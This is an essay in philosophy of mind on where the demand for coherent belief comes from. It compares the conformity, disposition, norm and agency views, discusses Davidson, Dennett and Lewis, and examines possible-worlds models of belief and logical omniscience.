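# Why beliefs should be coherent: the nature of belief or the demands of rational agency

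## What is coherence in belief, and why does its source matter?

A person's beliefs are coherent when they do not contradict one another and the person accepts what plainly follows from them. Philosophers, logicians and decision theorists mostly agree that incoherence is a kind of irrationality, but they disagree about why. Some think the demand for coherence comes from the nature of belief, much as the rules of chess are part of the game. Others think it comes from the needs of an agent who wants to act well or to get things right.

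An invented example shows the difference. Nadia is out of milk. She believes the corner shop shuts at five and stays shut until morning. She has just looked at her watch and believes it is past five. She also believes the shop is open, and she is putting on her coat to go there.

### What a belief is

In everyday English, "I believe" often signals faith or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the standard philosophical usage, in which to believe something is just to take it to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are standing states, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. While Nadia slept last night, she still believed that the shop shuts at five. The belief becomes *occurrent* when she consciously thinks of it.

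A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. If Nadia believes that the shop is open when it is shut, she is mistaken, but merely wanting it to be open would not be a mistake. A belief also guides action. According to *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), most theorists think that beliefs form a single category because believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these features is more fundamental. Representationalists take a belief to be something the mind stores, perhaps a sentence in an inner code. Their opponents identify it with a pattern of behaviour and reaction, which two beings could share even if their internal workings had nothing in common. Both sides can accept, as a working definition, that a belief is a standing state that represents the world and guides action.

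### Consistency, closure and credence

A set of beliefs is *consistent* if all of them could be true together. Any two of Nadia's three beliefs are consistent. A shop that shuts at five can be open at four, a shop that is open after five may shut at six, and a shop that shuts at five is shut once five has passed. But all three beliefs can't be true together, so they are inconsistent and at least one must be false.

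A set of beliefs is *closed* if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Suppose Nadia's brother believes that the shop shuts at five and that it is past five, but has no opinion on whether the shop is open. His beliefs are consistent but not closed, because they don't include the consequence that the shop is shut.

Closure and consistency are distinct demands, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes how to derive consistency from closure using two assumptions. Nadia's beliefs about the closing time and the hour imply that the shop is not open. If her beliefs were closed, she would believe both that it is open and that it is not. If believing the negation of a claim amounts to disbelieving the claim, and nobody can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, then nobody with inconsistent beliefs can satisfy closure.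 Without those assumptions, closure does not rule out inconsistent beliefs. By the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, every proposition is a consequence of an inconsistent set, so if Nadia's beliefs were closed, she would believe everything.

Unrestricted closure is too strong a demand on real people. Someone who believes that the shop is shut would also have to believe that the shop is shut or pigs can fly, and so on without end. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that people should not clutter their minds with such things. Defenders of closure therefore usually restrict it, for instance to consequences that the believer cares about or is attending to.

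Belief also seems to come in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are *probabilistically coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. In *Coherence*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation. These add up to 1.1, but they should add up to 1.

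The same laws apply to Nadia's credences. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 that the shop shuts at five and 0.9 that it is past five. The shop can be open only if at least one of these claims is false. Each has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that the shop is open is at most 0.2. If her credence that it is open is also 0.9, she is incoherent. If her credence in each of the three claims were only 0.6, she would break no law of probability, even though she would think each more likely than not and the three cannot all be true. Philosophers have not settled how credence relates to plain belief.

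### Fitting together and following the evidence

A *coherence requirement* is a rule that forbids certain combinations of mental states, whatever the evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the shop or the time can tell from a list of Nadia's beliefs that something has gone wrong, but not which belief she should drop. On the most common reading, Nadia can satisfy the requirement by giving up any one of the three.

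The word "coherence" is also used more loosely. The belief that the cat has muddy paws fits better with the belief that it has been outside than with the belief that it has stayed in. But Worsnip points out that this depends on the circumstances, since the second pair of beliefs is not odd if there is a tub of mud in the house. Nadia's three beliefs clash in any circumstances because of their form, and the dispute about the source of coherence concerns clashes of this kind.

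Nadia needs evidence to work out which belief to give up, and using evidence well is different from having beliefs that fit together. Philosophers now call having attitudes that fit together *structural rationality*, and responding correctly to reasons, including evidence, *substantive rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of belief in astrology, which is unreasonable because the evidence is against it, even though an astrologer's beliefs may fit together. Nadia could be the opposite case, with some evidence for each belief (a sign on the door, a working watch, a light in the window) even though her beliefs conflict.

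A second example in the same entry suggests that incoherence is not the same thing as failing to respond to reasons. Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he also believes that he cannot fly, he is incoherent, but it would be strange to conclude that his delusions had given him a good reason to think he can fly. John Broome, whose work shaped much of this debate, pointed out that every proposition follows from itself, so if beliefs supplied reasons for whatever follows from them, every belief would make itself reasonable.

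Some philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, still try to explain structural rationality in terms of substantive rationality. Kiesewetter proposes that a combination of attitudes is incoherent when at least one of them is bound to lack adequate support, whatever the person's situation. This is plausible for flat contradictions, since no body of evidence sufficiently supports both a claim and its negation. The proposal is harder to apply to credences. Suppose the evidence about tomorrow's weather permits a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.61, and so a credence in no rain of either 0.4 or 0.39. Someone who combines 0.61 with 0.4 has two credences that are each permissible but add up to 1.01 instead of 1. One can reply that evidence never allows such a choice, or that it permits a single vague credence instead of several sharp ones. Neither reply is obviously wrong, but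 both rely on a contested theory of evidence, so it seems safer to treat coherence separately from substantive rationality.

### Four answers

For a long time, few people thought that coherence needed defending. Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, a review of Worsnip's book of the same title, describes a tradition in which one could sensibly question the demands of morality but not those of coherence. Over the past twenty-five years or so, philosophers have turned against that tradition. Part of the difficulty is that coherence seems to play no role in deliberation. A person who wonders whether the shop is open thinks about signs, lights and the time, and hardly ever about whether a given answer would make her coherent. There are four main accounts of where the demand for coherence comes from, and each describes Nadia differently.

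On the *conformity view*, anything with beliefs must in fact be coherent to some degree. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, puts it as the claim that beliefs, desires and similar attitudes can appear only in largely rational patterns. The rules of rationality then describe believers as well as setting a standard for them. Many defenders are interpretationists, who hold that having a belief consists in being a system whose behaviour makes most sense when we attribute that belief to it. Taken strictly, the conformity view implies that Nadia does not really believe all three things. Perhaps she only hopes that the shop is open. Ludwig allows for some irrationality, but only against a background of rational thought. Nadia can really be muddled about opening hours because she also believes that shops sell milk, that coats are warm and that the street is downstairs,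 whereas a mind containing only such muddles would have no beliefs.

On the *disposition view*, a believer may be incoherent but must tend to repair the incoherence once aware of it. Worsnip uses this idea to define incoherence in *What is (in)coherence?*. A set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one under *full transparency*, when she knows and consciously attends to the attitudes she has. Nadia can therefore believe all three things, so long as she has not put them together. She read the sign last week, glanced at her watch a minute ago, and set off for the shop out of habit. When somebody recites the three beliefs back to her, she should give up at least one. If she calmly agreed to all three and still headed for the shop, Worsnip would conclude that at least one of them was something less than a belief,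 such as a pretence or a supposition. Helton defends a related view. She allows that people may form beliefs on very poor evidence and cling to them afterwards, but holds that a state they have no capacity to revise in response to evidence is not a belief.

The *norm view* requires less of believers' actual psychology. It holds that belief is by nature subject to coherence requirements, however often believers break them. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, so a functionalist may say that someone who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, will *typically* come to believe the other. Nick Zangwill, who defends the norm view, holds that it is part of the essence of belief that she *should*. On this view, Nadia believes all three things outright and is breaking a rule that applies to her because they are beliefs.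 If she had only imagined the shop open and then imagined it shut, she would not have broken any rule.

The usual comparison is with chess, where a player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule but is still playing the game. If she keeps ignoring the rules after others correct her, she is no longer playing chess. Similarly, the account of thought in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic requires a thinker to be sensitive to logical mistakes, perhaps with some prompting. The more of this sensitivity a defender of the norm view requires, the harder it is to distinguish that view from the disposition view.

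The *agency view* instead derives coherence requirements from what a rational agent needs in order to act well or be accurate. On versions that start from action, Nadia's trouble is practical. If she goes to the shop and the sign and the watch are right, she will have wasted a trip. If she stays at home and the light in the window was the better guide, she will go without milk unnecessarily. On versions that start from accuracy, someone who wants only true beliefs has certainly failed if her beliefs are inconsistent, and Nadia can know this without checking the shop. For credences, some theorists appeal to Dutch books, sets of bets that an incoherent person would accept and that together guarantee her a loss. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality object that this loss will almost certainly never happen, so it seems to be a symptom of her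 irrationality rather than its cause.

### What depends on the answer

The conformity, disposition and norm views all place the source of the coherence requirements in the nature of belief, but they differ over how far a believer can violate them. On the conformity view, she can violate them only up to a limit. On the disposition view, she can violate them if she doesn't notice that she is doing so or has some tendency to correct it. On the norm view, she can violate them knowingly and as often as she likes, but her beliefs will be defective.

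This matters most when the contradictions are glaring. Suppose Nadia contradicts herself about the shop, the day of the week and her own address. An observer might conclude that her beliefs are terrible, or that she has no beliefs on these subjects. The norm and agency views support the first conclusion, while the conformity view supports the second if the disorder is severe enough. On the disposition view, the observer does not yet know enough to decide, and should point out the contradictions and watch what Nadia does.

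The source of coherence requirements also determines whom they bind. Many genuine rules can be ignored because they rest on convention and have no authority of their own. Worsnip's examples are Victorian etiquette and the grammar of French in 1931. Coherence does not seem to be a convention. If it comes from the nature of belief, it applies to every possible believer, and the only way to escape it is to stop believing things. If it comes from the needs of agents, it applies to those who have the needs. The agency view would then give no grounds for criticizing a creature that formed beliefs but never acted on them and did not care whether they were true. It is doubtful that such a creature could exist. Ludwig assumes that nothing can have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. If that is right, every believer is an agent, and the two explanations may apply to the same beings.

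The choice between the four views seems less academic for artificial systems than for human beings, who plainly have beliefs. Older writers mostly held that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only on very permissive theories, but Mandelbaum and Ballarini think that large language models might have them on a wider range of theories. A language model can state in one conversation that the shop is open and in the next that it is shut. On the conformity view, but not on the norm or agency views, such contradictions are evidence that the model lacks beliefs if they happen often enough.

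## Why did Davidson, Dennett and Lewis think a believer must be largely rational?

The conformity view became influential mainly through three American philosophers of the late twentieth century, Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis. Davidson came to it by asking how we can understand a stranger's speech, Dennett by asking how we can predict what a complicated system will do, and Lewis by asking what words like "belief" mean.

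### Interpreting a stranger

Suppose an interpreter meets a man whose language is unrelated to any she knows, and she has no dictionary or translator. Davidson called her task *radical interpretation*, adapting a thought experiment of his teacher W. V. O. Quine. As Ellis describes the procedure in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter can observe what the man says and the circumstances in which he says it. Davidson also assumes that she can tell when he holds a sentence to be true, even though she doesn't yet know what it means.

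The man holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit runs past, and at no other time. The obvious translation is "There's a rabbit", but that is right only if he believes a rabbit is there. If he thought the small furry things were the spirits of his ancestors, "Gavagai" might mean "There's a spirit". He holds the sentence true because of what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. She can't find out his beliefs first, since much of the evidence for them is what he says, so she has to work out both together.

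Davidson borrowed a method from Frank Ramsey, a pioneer of decision theory, who had to separate how much a person wants something from how likely they think it is. Ramsey held one unknown fixed while solving for the other. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed by assuming that the man mostly believes what she believes about their surroundings and reasons much as she does. This assumption is the *principle of charity*. It lets her match "Gavagai" to rabbits, do the same for other sentences about visible things, and use those to interpret sentences about things nobody can see.

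Eventually the man will do something that makes no sense if she assumes he agrees with her. For example, he might creep up on a rabbit-shaped rock with his spear raised. She then concludes that he has mistaken the rock for a rabbit. According to Ellis, Davidson thinks the purpose of the concept of belief is to account for such differences between what a speaker holds true and what is true.

Charity extends to logic. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, quotes Davidson's proposal that the interpreter lay standard logic over the whole new language like a grid, instead of looking for words such as "and" and "not" one at a time. Quine had pointed out that we do something similar in our own language. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that he is taking the question in two senses, not that he is affirming and denying the same thing.

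Nadia's three inconsistent beliefs about the corner shop show why an interpreter would need to assume that a believer is largely rational. Suppose the interpreter knows that Nadia wants milk and sees her walking to the shop. If she acts sensibly on her beliefs, the walk is evidence that she thinks the shop is open. Without that assumption, the walk fits just as well with a belief that the shop is shut, or that it burned down last year, because nothing settles what a person with those beliefs would do. Listening to her doesn't help either. If accepting one sentence places no limit on what else she accepts, then her saying "The shop is shut" does not count against her also believing that it is open. *Delusions and Madmen*, by Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, quotes Jerry Fodor's summary of this argument, which he found in Dennett's work: "without rationality any behavior is compatible with any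 beliefs and desires."

### From finding out to being

So far the argument concerns how to find out what someone believes, and Ellis objects that this need not reveal what belief is. Even if an interpreter must assume that people are rational, there may be believers she could never interpret.

In the 1970s Davidson held that all understanding of speech involves radical interpretation, even between neighbours who share a language. He later gave this up and said that his account was not meant to show directly how people understand each other in real life. Ellis explains that interpretationism, the view that being interpretable is all there is to having beliefs, allows a direct move from the conditions for interpreting a person to the conditions for having beliefs. But someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations has no reason to accept this view. Ellis finds little support for it in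 Davidson's writings, and what he does find already relies on the importance of interpretation, though he does not conclude that the view is false.

Interpretationists can reply by imagining an interpreter who knows everything the man does and would do in every circumstance. Davidson thought that she would know everything he believes. A critic has to say that even she could miss some belief, and must then explain what makes this hidden state a belief. *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, from the website of the philosopher Martin Stokhof, raises the possibility that theories which drop Davidson's assumption are no longer about the same phenomenon. These points raise some difficulty for the critic, but they don't show that the critic is wrong. Davidson's case is stronger where it doesn't depend on an interpreter.

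### What makes a belief the belief it is

In "Incoherence and Irrationality", an essay collected in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) asks what makes a mental state the belief that it is about to rain rather than a belief about something else. He answers that the state has certain connections to the world and to other attitudes. It tends to make someone who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. If she also thinks that it always pours when it rains, she will expect a downpour. If she has no such expectation and no interest in umbrellas, it becomes doubtful that the state was ever a belief about rain. A belief can lose some of these connections, but if it loses most of them, there is no longer a belief to call irrational.

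Davidson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a creature with beliefs is generally rational. He illustrates the point with someone who wants to rent a house. She prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each time the extra cost is small. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because that difference in cost is big enough to matter. These preferences are inconsistent by the standards of decision theory, since whichever house she picks, she prefers another. She can answer that those are Davidson's standards and not hers. She may add that she would take the large house if all three were on offer, because she prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is unavailable.

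Davidson admits that he would have trouble explaining why this is irrational. He could threaten her with a Dutch book, but that argument needs many questionable assumptions. He decides that his mistake was trying to win her agreement. On his view, everyone who has preferences already subscribes to the principles of decision theory, whether she knows it or not, so if she violates them she goes against her own principles. He then concedes that "subscribe" is misleading, since nobody can decline.

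The example of rain makes it plausible that beliefs need many connections to one another, but leaves open how many and which ones. Davidson says that there is no list of basic principles of rationality, and that we can make sense of an oddity against various kinds of background.

### Contradictions kept apart

Davidson accepted that people can contradict themselves. In "Deception and Division", another essay in the collection, he considers a man who deceives himself about going bald, and who believes both that he is bald and that he is not. Davidson denies that the second belief implies that the man does *not* believe he is bald. If it did, we would contradict ourselves in describing him, because we have already said that he believes he is bald. Davidson therefore gives up an assumption used to derive consistency from closure, namely that nobody can believe and disbelieve the same thing at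 once.

Davidson also refuses to add the two beliefs together and say that the man believes he is both bald and not bald. He thinks nothing a person could say or do would be good enough evidence for attributing such an obvious contradiction. If the man says "I am and I'm not", we should look for another meaning, perhaps that he is bald on top but not at the sides. So a person can believe a claim and also believe its negation, provided he does not put the two together.

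Davidson's main example of how this might happen is Carlos, who is about to take his driving test. Carlos has failed twice and his instructor has been discouraging, but he knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He realises that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail. Because the thought of failing again is painful, he has a motive to make himself believe that he will pass. He dwells on the encouraging signs, perhaps looks for more, and comes to believe it. His efforts continue only because he remains aware of the bad evidence.

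We usually explain a belief by citing a cause that is also a reason for it. But Carlos's wish to avoid pain causes his belief that he will pass without being evidence that he will. One person's mental state often causes another person's without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives his example of someone who grows a beautiful flower to tempt a neighbour into the garden. The grower's desire causes the neighbour to crave a look at the flower, but it is not the neighbour's reason for the craving. Davidson suggests that one part of a mind can affect another in the same way. Carlos normally follows the principle that one should believe what the total evidence supports. His wish has walled off that principle, so he can keep his hopeful belief despite the evidence against it.

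Davidson calls these boundaries conceptual aids for describing irrationality coherently, and nobody discovers them by looking inward. They do not divide Carlos into two separate minds, because both of his beliefs must draw on the same huge stock of beliefs about cars, tests and examiners. Otherwise they would not be about the same test and would not conflict. If he considered all his beliefs at once, the boundary would disappear and he would lose one of the two beliefs.

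This overlap is Davidson's best answer to Ota (2005). In *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか* ("How are irrational beliefs explained?"), Ota objects that a divided mind is inconsistent with Davidson's own holism, the doctrine that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole system. The answer works as long as the boundaries are few and leave most of the system intact. John Heil thinks the boundaries are unnecessary. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses Heil's example of Wayne, who insults a student against his own better judgement, and whose lapse Heil explains without dividing his mind. But Wayne's conflict is between a judgement and an action. It is harder to see how to avoid a division when a man's belief that he is bald sustains his belief that he is not.

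Davidson's view has more trouble with the possibility that one part of a mind is wholly irrational. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, describes a component modelled on Freud's id, which engages in a basic form of wish-fulfilment and does not follow rational norms. Even if Freud was wrong about human beings, Gibson argues, the scientific possibility of such a component would show that rationality is not necessary for having beliefs and desires. A defender of Davidson can deny that the id produces beliefs, but needs a reason other than the principle of charity, since that is in dispute.

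### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett was more interested in prediction than in translation. One of his early examples was a chess-playing computer. In principle, an opponent could predict its moves by tracing the current through its circuits, which Dennett called taking the *physical stance*. She could also take the *design stance* and assume that the program works as its makers intended. In practice she will do better to take the *intentional stance* and suppose that the computer wants to win, knows the position on the board, and will choose a good move. Someone who takes this stance works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a believer just is a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

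The strategy can't predict what someone will do on the basis of contradictory beliefs. Suppose Nadia wants milk. If she believes that the shop is open, she should go, and if she believes that it is shut, she should stay at home. A predictor who attributes both beliefs to her can't tell which she will do. When a prediction fails, he can first look for a better set of beliefs. Perhaps Nadia misread her watch. If no set of beliefs makes sense of what she did, Dennett thinks the predictor should move to the design or physical stance and explain her walk by habit or tiredness. In a passage that O'Brien quotes, Dennett says that when we are irrational, "the cases defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire."

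Dennett is stricter here than Davidson, who would allow that Nadia has both beliefs but would draw a boundary between them. Dennett thinks there may be no complete and correct account of what she believed as she put on her coat.

Smithies and colleagues, building on Fodor, make several objections to the claim that prediction needs rationality. We can predict what an irrational person will do if we know roughly how irrational they are and allow for it. We can also predict behaviour that isn't rational at all. A man whose trousers fall down in public will probably blush, though blushing is not a sensible way to achieve anything. And a hypothesis can make sense even if it yields no useful predictions. For example, we can understand rival theories of the origin of the universe even when present evidence can't decide between them.

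Interpretationists have a good reply about the blush. We predict it because we think the man has noticed his trousers, realises that people can see him, and wishes they couldn't. Those attitudes fit together rationally, and if he did nothing but change colour, we would have no grounds for attributing them to him. The comparison with the universe assumes that beliefs, like the universe's origins, are hidden facts, and interpretationists deny this. But the critics seem to be right about the amount of rationality required. If the point of attributing beliefs is to predict behaviour, a system can be irrational to any degree in some respects, as long as it is irrational in a regular way.

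### Lewis and everyday psychology

Lewis's argument doesn't require beliefs to be open to interpretation, so Ellis's objection does not touch it. Smithies and colleagues reconstruct it in five premises:

1. A theory defines its theoretical terms by describing what the things they name cause and what causes them. A gluon, for instance, is whatever plays the part that particle physics assigns to gluons.
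2. It is therefore true by definition that gluons play this part if they exist, although only evidence can show that they do exist.
3. Everybody has an implicit grasp of a theory of the mind, known as *folk psychology*, and uses it to explain and predict what other people do.
4. "Belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology.
5. Folk psychology gives belief a causal role that is at least modestly rational. Perception and reasoning produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce sensible actions.

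It follows that anyone who has beliefs is at least modestly rational. Lewis wrote that according to folk psychology we have "a modicum of rationality", and he asked for no more. He also allowed that a state can count as a belief if it comes close enough to filling the role. People would therefore still have beliefs even if reasoning experiments showed them to be less logical than we ordinarily suppose. Lewis would have been satisfied if the assumption of rationality were very firmly built into our ordinary picture of the mind, even if it were not true by definition.

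The most doubtful premise is that "belief" is a theoretical term. Theories also contain words that people understood beforehand, and "belief" might be one of them. Lewis defended the premise with a story from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In the story, our ancestors talked only about outward things and behaviour until some genius explained the behaviour by inventing a theory of mental states. Lewis knew that this never happened, but he claimed that our words for mental states mean what they would have meant if it had.

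Smithies and colleagues reply that those ancestors lacked our knowledge of our own minds from the inside. We know what it is like to feel convinced of something even if we have no theory of what such feelings cause. So we can imagine a "madman", in Lewis's technical sense, whose feelings of conviction have none of the usual causes and effects. Lewis agreed that a single madman could have beliefs, since his inner states would be of the same type as states that play the normal role in most members of his species. The rationality requirement then applies to the species, and individual members can be exceptions. Smithies and colleagues then imagine a species made up entirely of madmen. They think its members would still have beliefs, because they would still feel convinced of things.

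A defender of Lewis should ask what these creatures are convinced *of*. Suppose one of them has a feeling of conviction that never arises from looking at shops, never leads him to a shop and never combines with any other thought. It is unclear what makes this a conviction that the shop is open rather than shut. Smithies and colleagues suggest that how the experience feels might settle its content, perhaps with help from causal links to the surroundings, but they don't develop the theory. Without such a theory, the mad species is not a clear counterexample.

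### The people of Gullible

O'Brien accepts much more of Davidson's approach. He agrees that we can learn about minds by studying interpretation, but he thinks interpreters need only find people intelligible, which doesn't require assuming that they are consistent. His example is an imaginary city called Gullible, whose inhabitants believe whatever anyone tells them. They regard trust as the highest virtue and expel people who doubt the word of others. For a long time this does little harm, because visitors mostly tell them the truth. Then tourists begin to lie to them for fun.

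The Gulliblians have found out for themselves that the earth is round, but they now also believe that it is flat. They say they expect no rain, yet they take their raincoats. They argue passionately that eating meat is murder and then eat steak tartare. Sometimes they can't decide what to do, such as whether to put up decorations when they believe both that it is Christmas and that it isn't. At any moment a Gulliblian is aware of at most one belief in each contradictory pair, and none of them believes an outright contradiction such as "it is Christmas and it isn't". Here O'Brien agrees with Davidson, but they disagree about how common contradictory pairs can be. Davidson thinks someone can have them only if most of their beliefs are consistent, whereas in Gullible they are widespread.

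O'Brien argues that we still understand the Gulliblians, because we can imagine living by their moral code. We too feel slighted when someone won't take our word for something, and they take this attitude further. But he thinks there are limits to what we could understand. If a drug in the water made people infer the opposite of what follows from their beliefs, we might be able to predict what they did without finding them intelligible. In his view, an interpreter must share a good deal with the people she interprets, but not necessarily any fixed set of logical rules.

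Davidson could reply that the Gulliblians are more coherent than they look. They want to treat people with respect and think this requires believing them, so they do. That pattern is rational, even though it doesn't follow the evidence. "Deception and Division" distinguishes between having evidence for a claim and having a motive to believe it, and the Gulliblians often have only the motive.

The example also relies on many beliefs that the tourists have not changed. A raincoat is evidence that its owner expects rain only if she believes that raincoats keep rain off. The steak shows something about the diner's view of meat only if he believes that steak is meat. If the tourists also convinced the Gulliblians that raincoats attract rain, that steak is a vegetable and that trust is a vice, and the Gulliblians kept their opposite beliefs, their behaviour would no longer favour one interpretation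 over another. The moral code that was supposed to explain them would be in doubt too. O'Brien grants that interpretation might fail if indecision became too common.

So the case shows that contradictions could be far more widespread than Davidson's remarks suggest, and that no particular subject has to be free of them. Davidson could accept most of this, since he denied that there is a list of basic principles. The case does not show that consistency is unnecessary.

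### How much rationality is left?

The more irrationality the conformity view allows, the less it requires of believers. Jackman turns this into a dilemma in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*. He argues against Davidson's claim that no strict laws connect types of belief with types of brain state. Jackman imagines a "cerebroscope", a device that detects a brain state which has so far always accompanied the belief that rhubarb is nourishing. The device then detects this state in someone who could not reasonably believe that rhubarb is nourishing. Davidson would say that the demands of rationality rule out attributing the belief to this person, whatever the device shows.

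Jackman asks how demanding this rationality is. If it includes full consistency and closure, people constantly fall short of it and we attribute beliefs to them anyway, so we have no reason to overrule the device. If it includes only the minimum that every mind meets, we might have to reject a reading that conflicted with it. But a functionalist can build that minimum into the description of how the brain is organised, and a device designed to detect states of that kind would never give such a reading. The philosopher Brian Loar tried to state the minimum in fifteen constraints. One is that a person who believes "neither this nor that" does not believe either of the two. Even this looks too strong if minds can be divided in Davidson's way, since Carlos might believe that he will neither pass nor get his licence, and also believe that he will pass.

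The conformity view is most plausible when it sets a low minimum, but that minimum explains little of what coherence seems to demand. Nadia easily meets it, yet she still ought to give up one of her three beliefs about the corner shop. Davidson explains this by saying that she has departed from standards that are her own, since nobody could have beliefs without mostly conforming to them. But doing something most of the time does not make it a standard, just as a woman who usually walks to work is not at fault when she takes the bus.

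Davidson saw that accepting a principle might involve more than conforming to it most of the time. In "Deception and Division" he suggests that we might also require that the person be more likely to conform when she has more time to think, less emotional stake in the conclusion, or someone to take her through the reasoning. This condition would distinguish Nadia's commitment to consistency from the other woman's habit of walking to work, and would bring Davidson close to the disposition view.

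## If beliefs are pictures of how the world might be, must they be closed and consistent?

Davidson, Dennett and Lewis argued that a believer must be fairly rational, but none of them required perfect rationality. A common way of representing beliefs in logic and decision theory, however, treats every believer as perfectly consistent and as believing everything that follows from their beliefs. These features follow from treating a state of belief as a picture of how the world might be, not from extra rules that believers must obey.

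### The possible-worlds model

The logician Jaakko Hintikka developed the model, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker later built a theory of belief around it. A *possible world* is a way things could be, with every question settled. A person's belief state is the set of worlds she has not ruled out, and she believes a claim when it is true in all of them. Berto, Hawke and Özgün describe the matching account of knowledge, on which someone knows whatever is true in every world in her set.

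Suppose Nadia cares about only two questions: whether it is past five and whether the corner shop is open. Four worlds cover every combination of answers.

| World | Time | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | past five | open |
| 2 | past five | shut |
| 3 | not yet five | open |
| 4 | not yet five | shut |

At first she rules out nothing. Then she looks at her watch, comes to believe that it is past five, and rules out worlds 3 and 4. She also believes that if it is past five, the shop is shut, so she rules out world 1. Only world 2 remains, and the shop is shut there, so she believes that it is shut. She doesn't need to infer this, because on this model believing it is just having ruled out the worlds where the shop is open. The model can't represent Nadia's brother, who accepts both premises but has no opinion about the shop. To have no opinion, he would have to keep a world in which the shop is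 open, but accepting both premises rules out all such worlds.

The reasoning is the same for any number of worlds. Let B be the set of worlds that a person has not ruled out, and let [p] be the set of worlds in which p is true. She believes p when every world in B is also in [p].

- *Closure.* If p entails q, then q is true wherever p is, so [p] lies inside [q]. If B lies inside [p], it therefore lies inside [q] as well. When she has several beliefs, B lies inside the overlap of their sets, and whatever they jointly entail is true throughout that overlap.
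- *Belief in every necessary truth.* A necessary truth is true in all possible worlds, so B lies inside its set whatever B is.
- *Consistency.* No world belongs to both [p] and [not-p], so B can lie inside both only if B is empty.

If Nadia came to believe that the shop was open and kept her other two beliefs, she would have to drop world 2 and have no worlds left. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, she would then believe everything. The usual remedy is to require that B contain at least one world.

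Stalnaker's account of belief gives a reason for requiring beliefs to be closed and consistent. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that, for Stalnaker, to believe something is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if the thing is true, and because it is true. Similarly, the needle of a working fuel gauge points to a quarter because the tank is a quarter full. The same position also indicates that the tank is less than half full, so the gauge doesn't need a second needle for that. No position indicates that the tank is both full and empty, because no tank could be in that state to move the needle there.

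The first two results are usually called *logical omniscience*, which extends to credences. If a person divides her credence among possible worlds, she can't have more credence in a claim than in something it entails, because every world where the claim is true is also a world where what it entails is true. She must also give a credence of 1 to every necessary truth. On this picture, nobody needs to be told to be coherent, because nobody could be incoherent. This is the conformity view with perfect coherence as the minimum, and it rests on a theory of what beliefs represent, without appealing to an interpreter.

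### Ignorance about words

Real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Bjerring and Tang point out that first-year students accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, although the theorem plausibly follows from those axioms. Andrew Wiles, who proved the theorem in the 1990s, must have been certain of the axioms long before he was certain of the theorem.

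Stalnaker's first reply is that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant about words. Schwarz gives an example in *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post. A man walking around in a T-shirt knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but he may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. He is unsure how the Fahrenheit scale works, and he expresses this as if he were unsure about the weather. Stalnaker thinks that someone who doubts a theorem is in a similar position. She doesn't know that a certain string of symbols expresses a necessary truth. That is a contingent fact about language, so it is false in some possible worlds and she can fail to believe it.

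But Stalnaker saw that this answer was incomplete. Suppose a logician knows that each axiom of her system expresses a truth, and that its rule of inference leads only from truths to truths. These are also facts about language, and together they entail that every theorem expresses a truth. If her beliefs are closed, she already knows that each theorem expresses a truth, however long its proof.

Chess raises a further difficulty, since it need not involve words. Schwarz describes making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. Someone could explain the mistake by saying that the bishop can go to a certain square, that he must then respond in one of two ways, and that each allows a checkmate, but he knew all of this before he moved.

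### Idealisation and lists of sentences

One could reply that the model describes an ideal believer, and that all sciences idealise. Whether this is a good defence depends on the reason for idealising. Physicists ignore friction to isolate other forces, which works when friction is small or can be added back later. Failures of deduction are not small, and nobody has a formula for adding them back. Economists may describe a market in equilibrium because real markets tend towards it. People do move towards the consequences of their beliefs when they think, but no amount of thinking would bring anyone close to believing all of them. The ideal believer could instead be a standard for judging real ones, but then the model doesn't explain why beliefs should be coherent, because we need some other reason to accept the standard. Finally, a theorist may idealise because she has no better model, and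 the strength of that defence depends on how poor the alternatives are.

The main alternative is the *stored-sentence model*, a form of representationalism on which a person believes whatever is on a list of sentences in her mind. Hardly any closure follows from this model. Nadia's brother could have both premises on his list without "The shop is shut". Nadia's list could include "The shop is shut and it is raining" without "It is raining". A list could also contain both a sentence and its negation. If such lists have to be coherent, that requirement must come from the way the mind processes them or from a norm.

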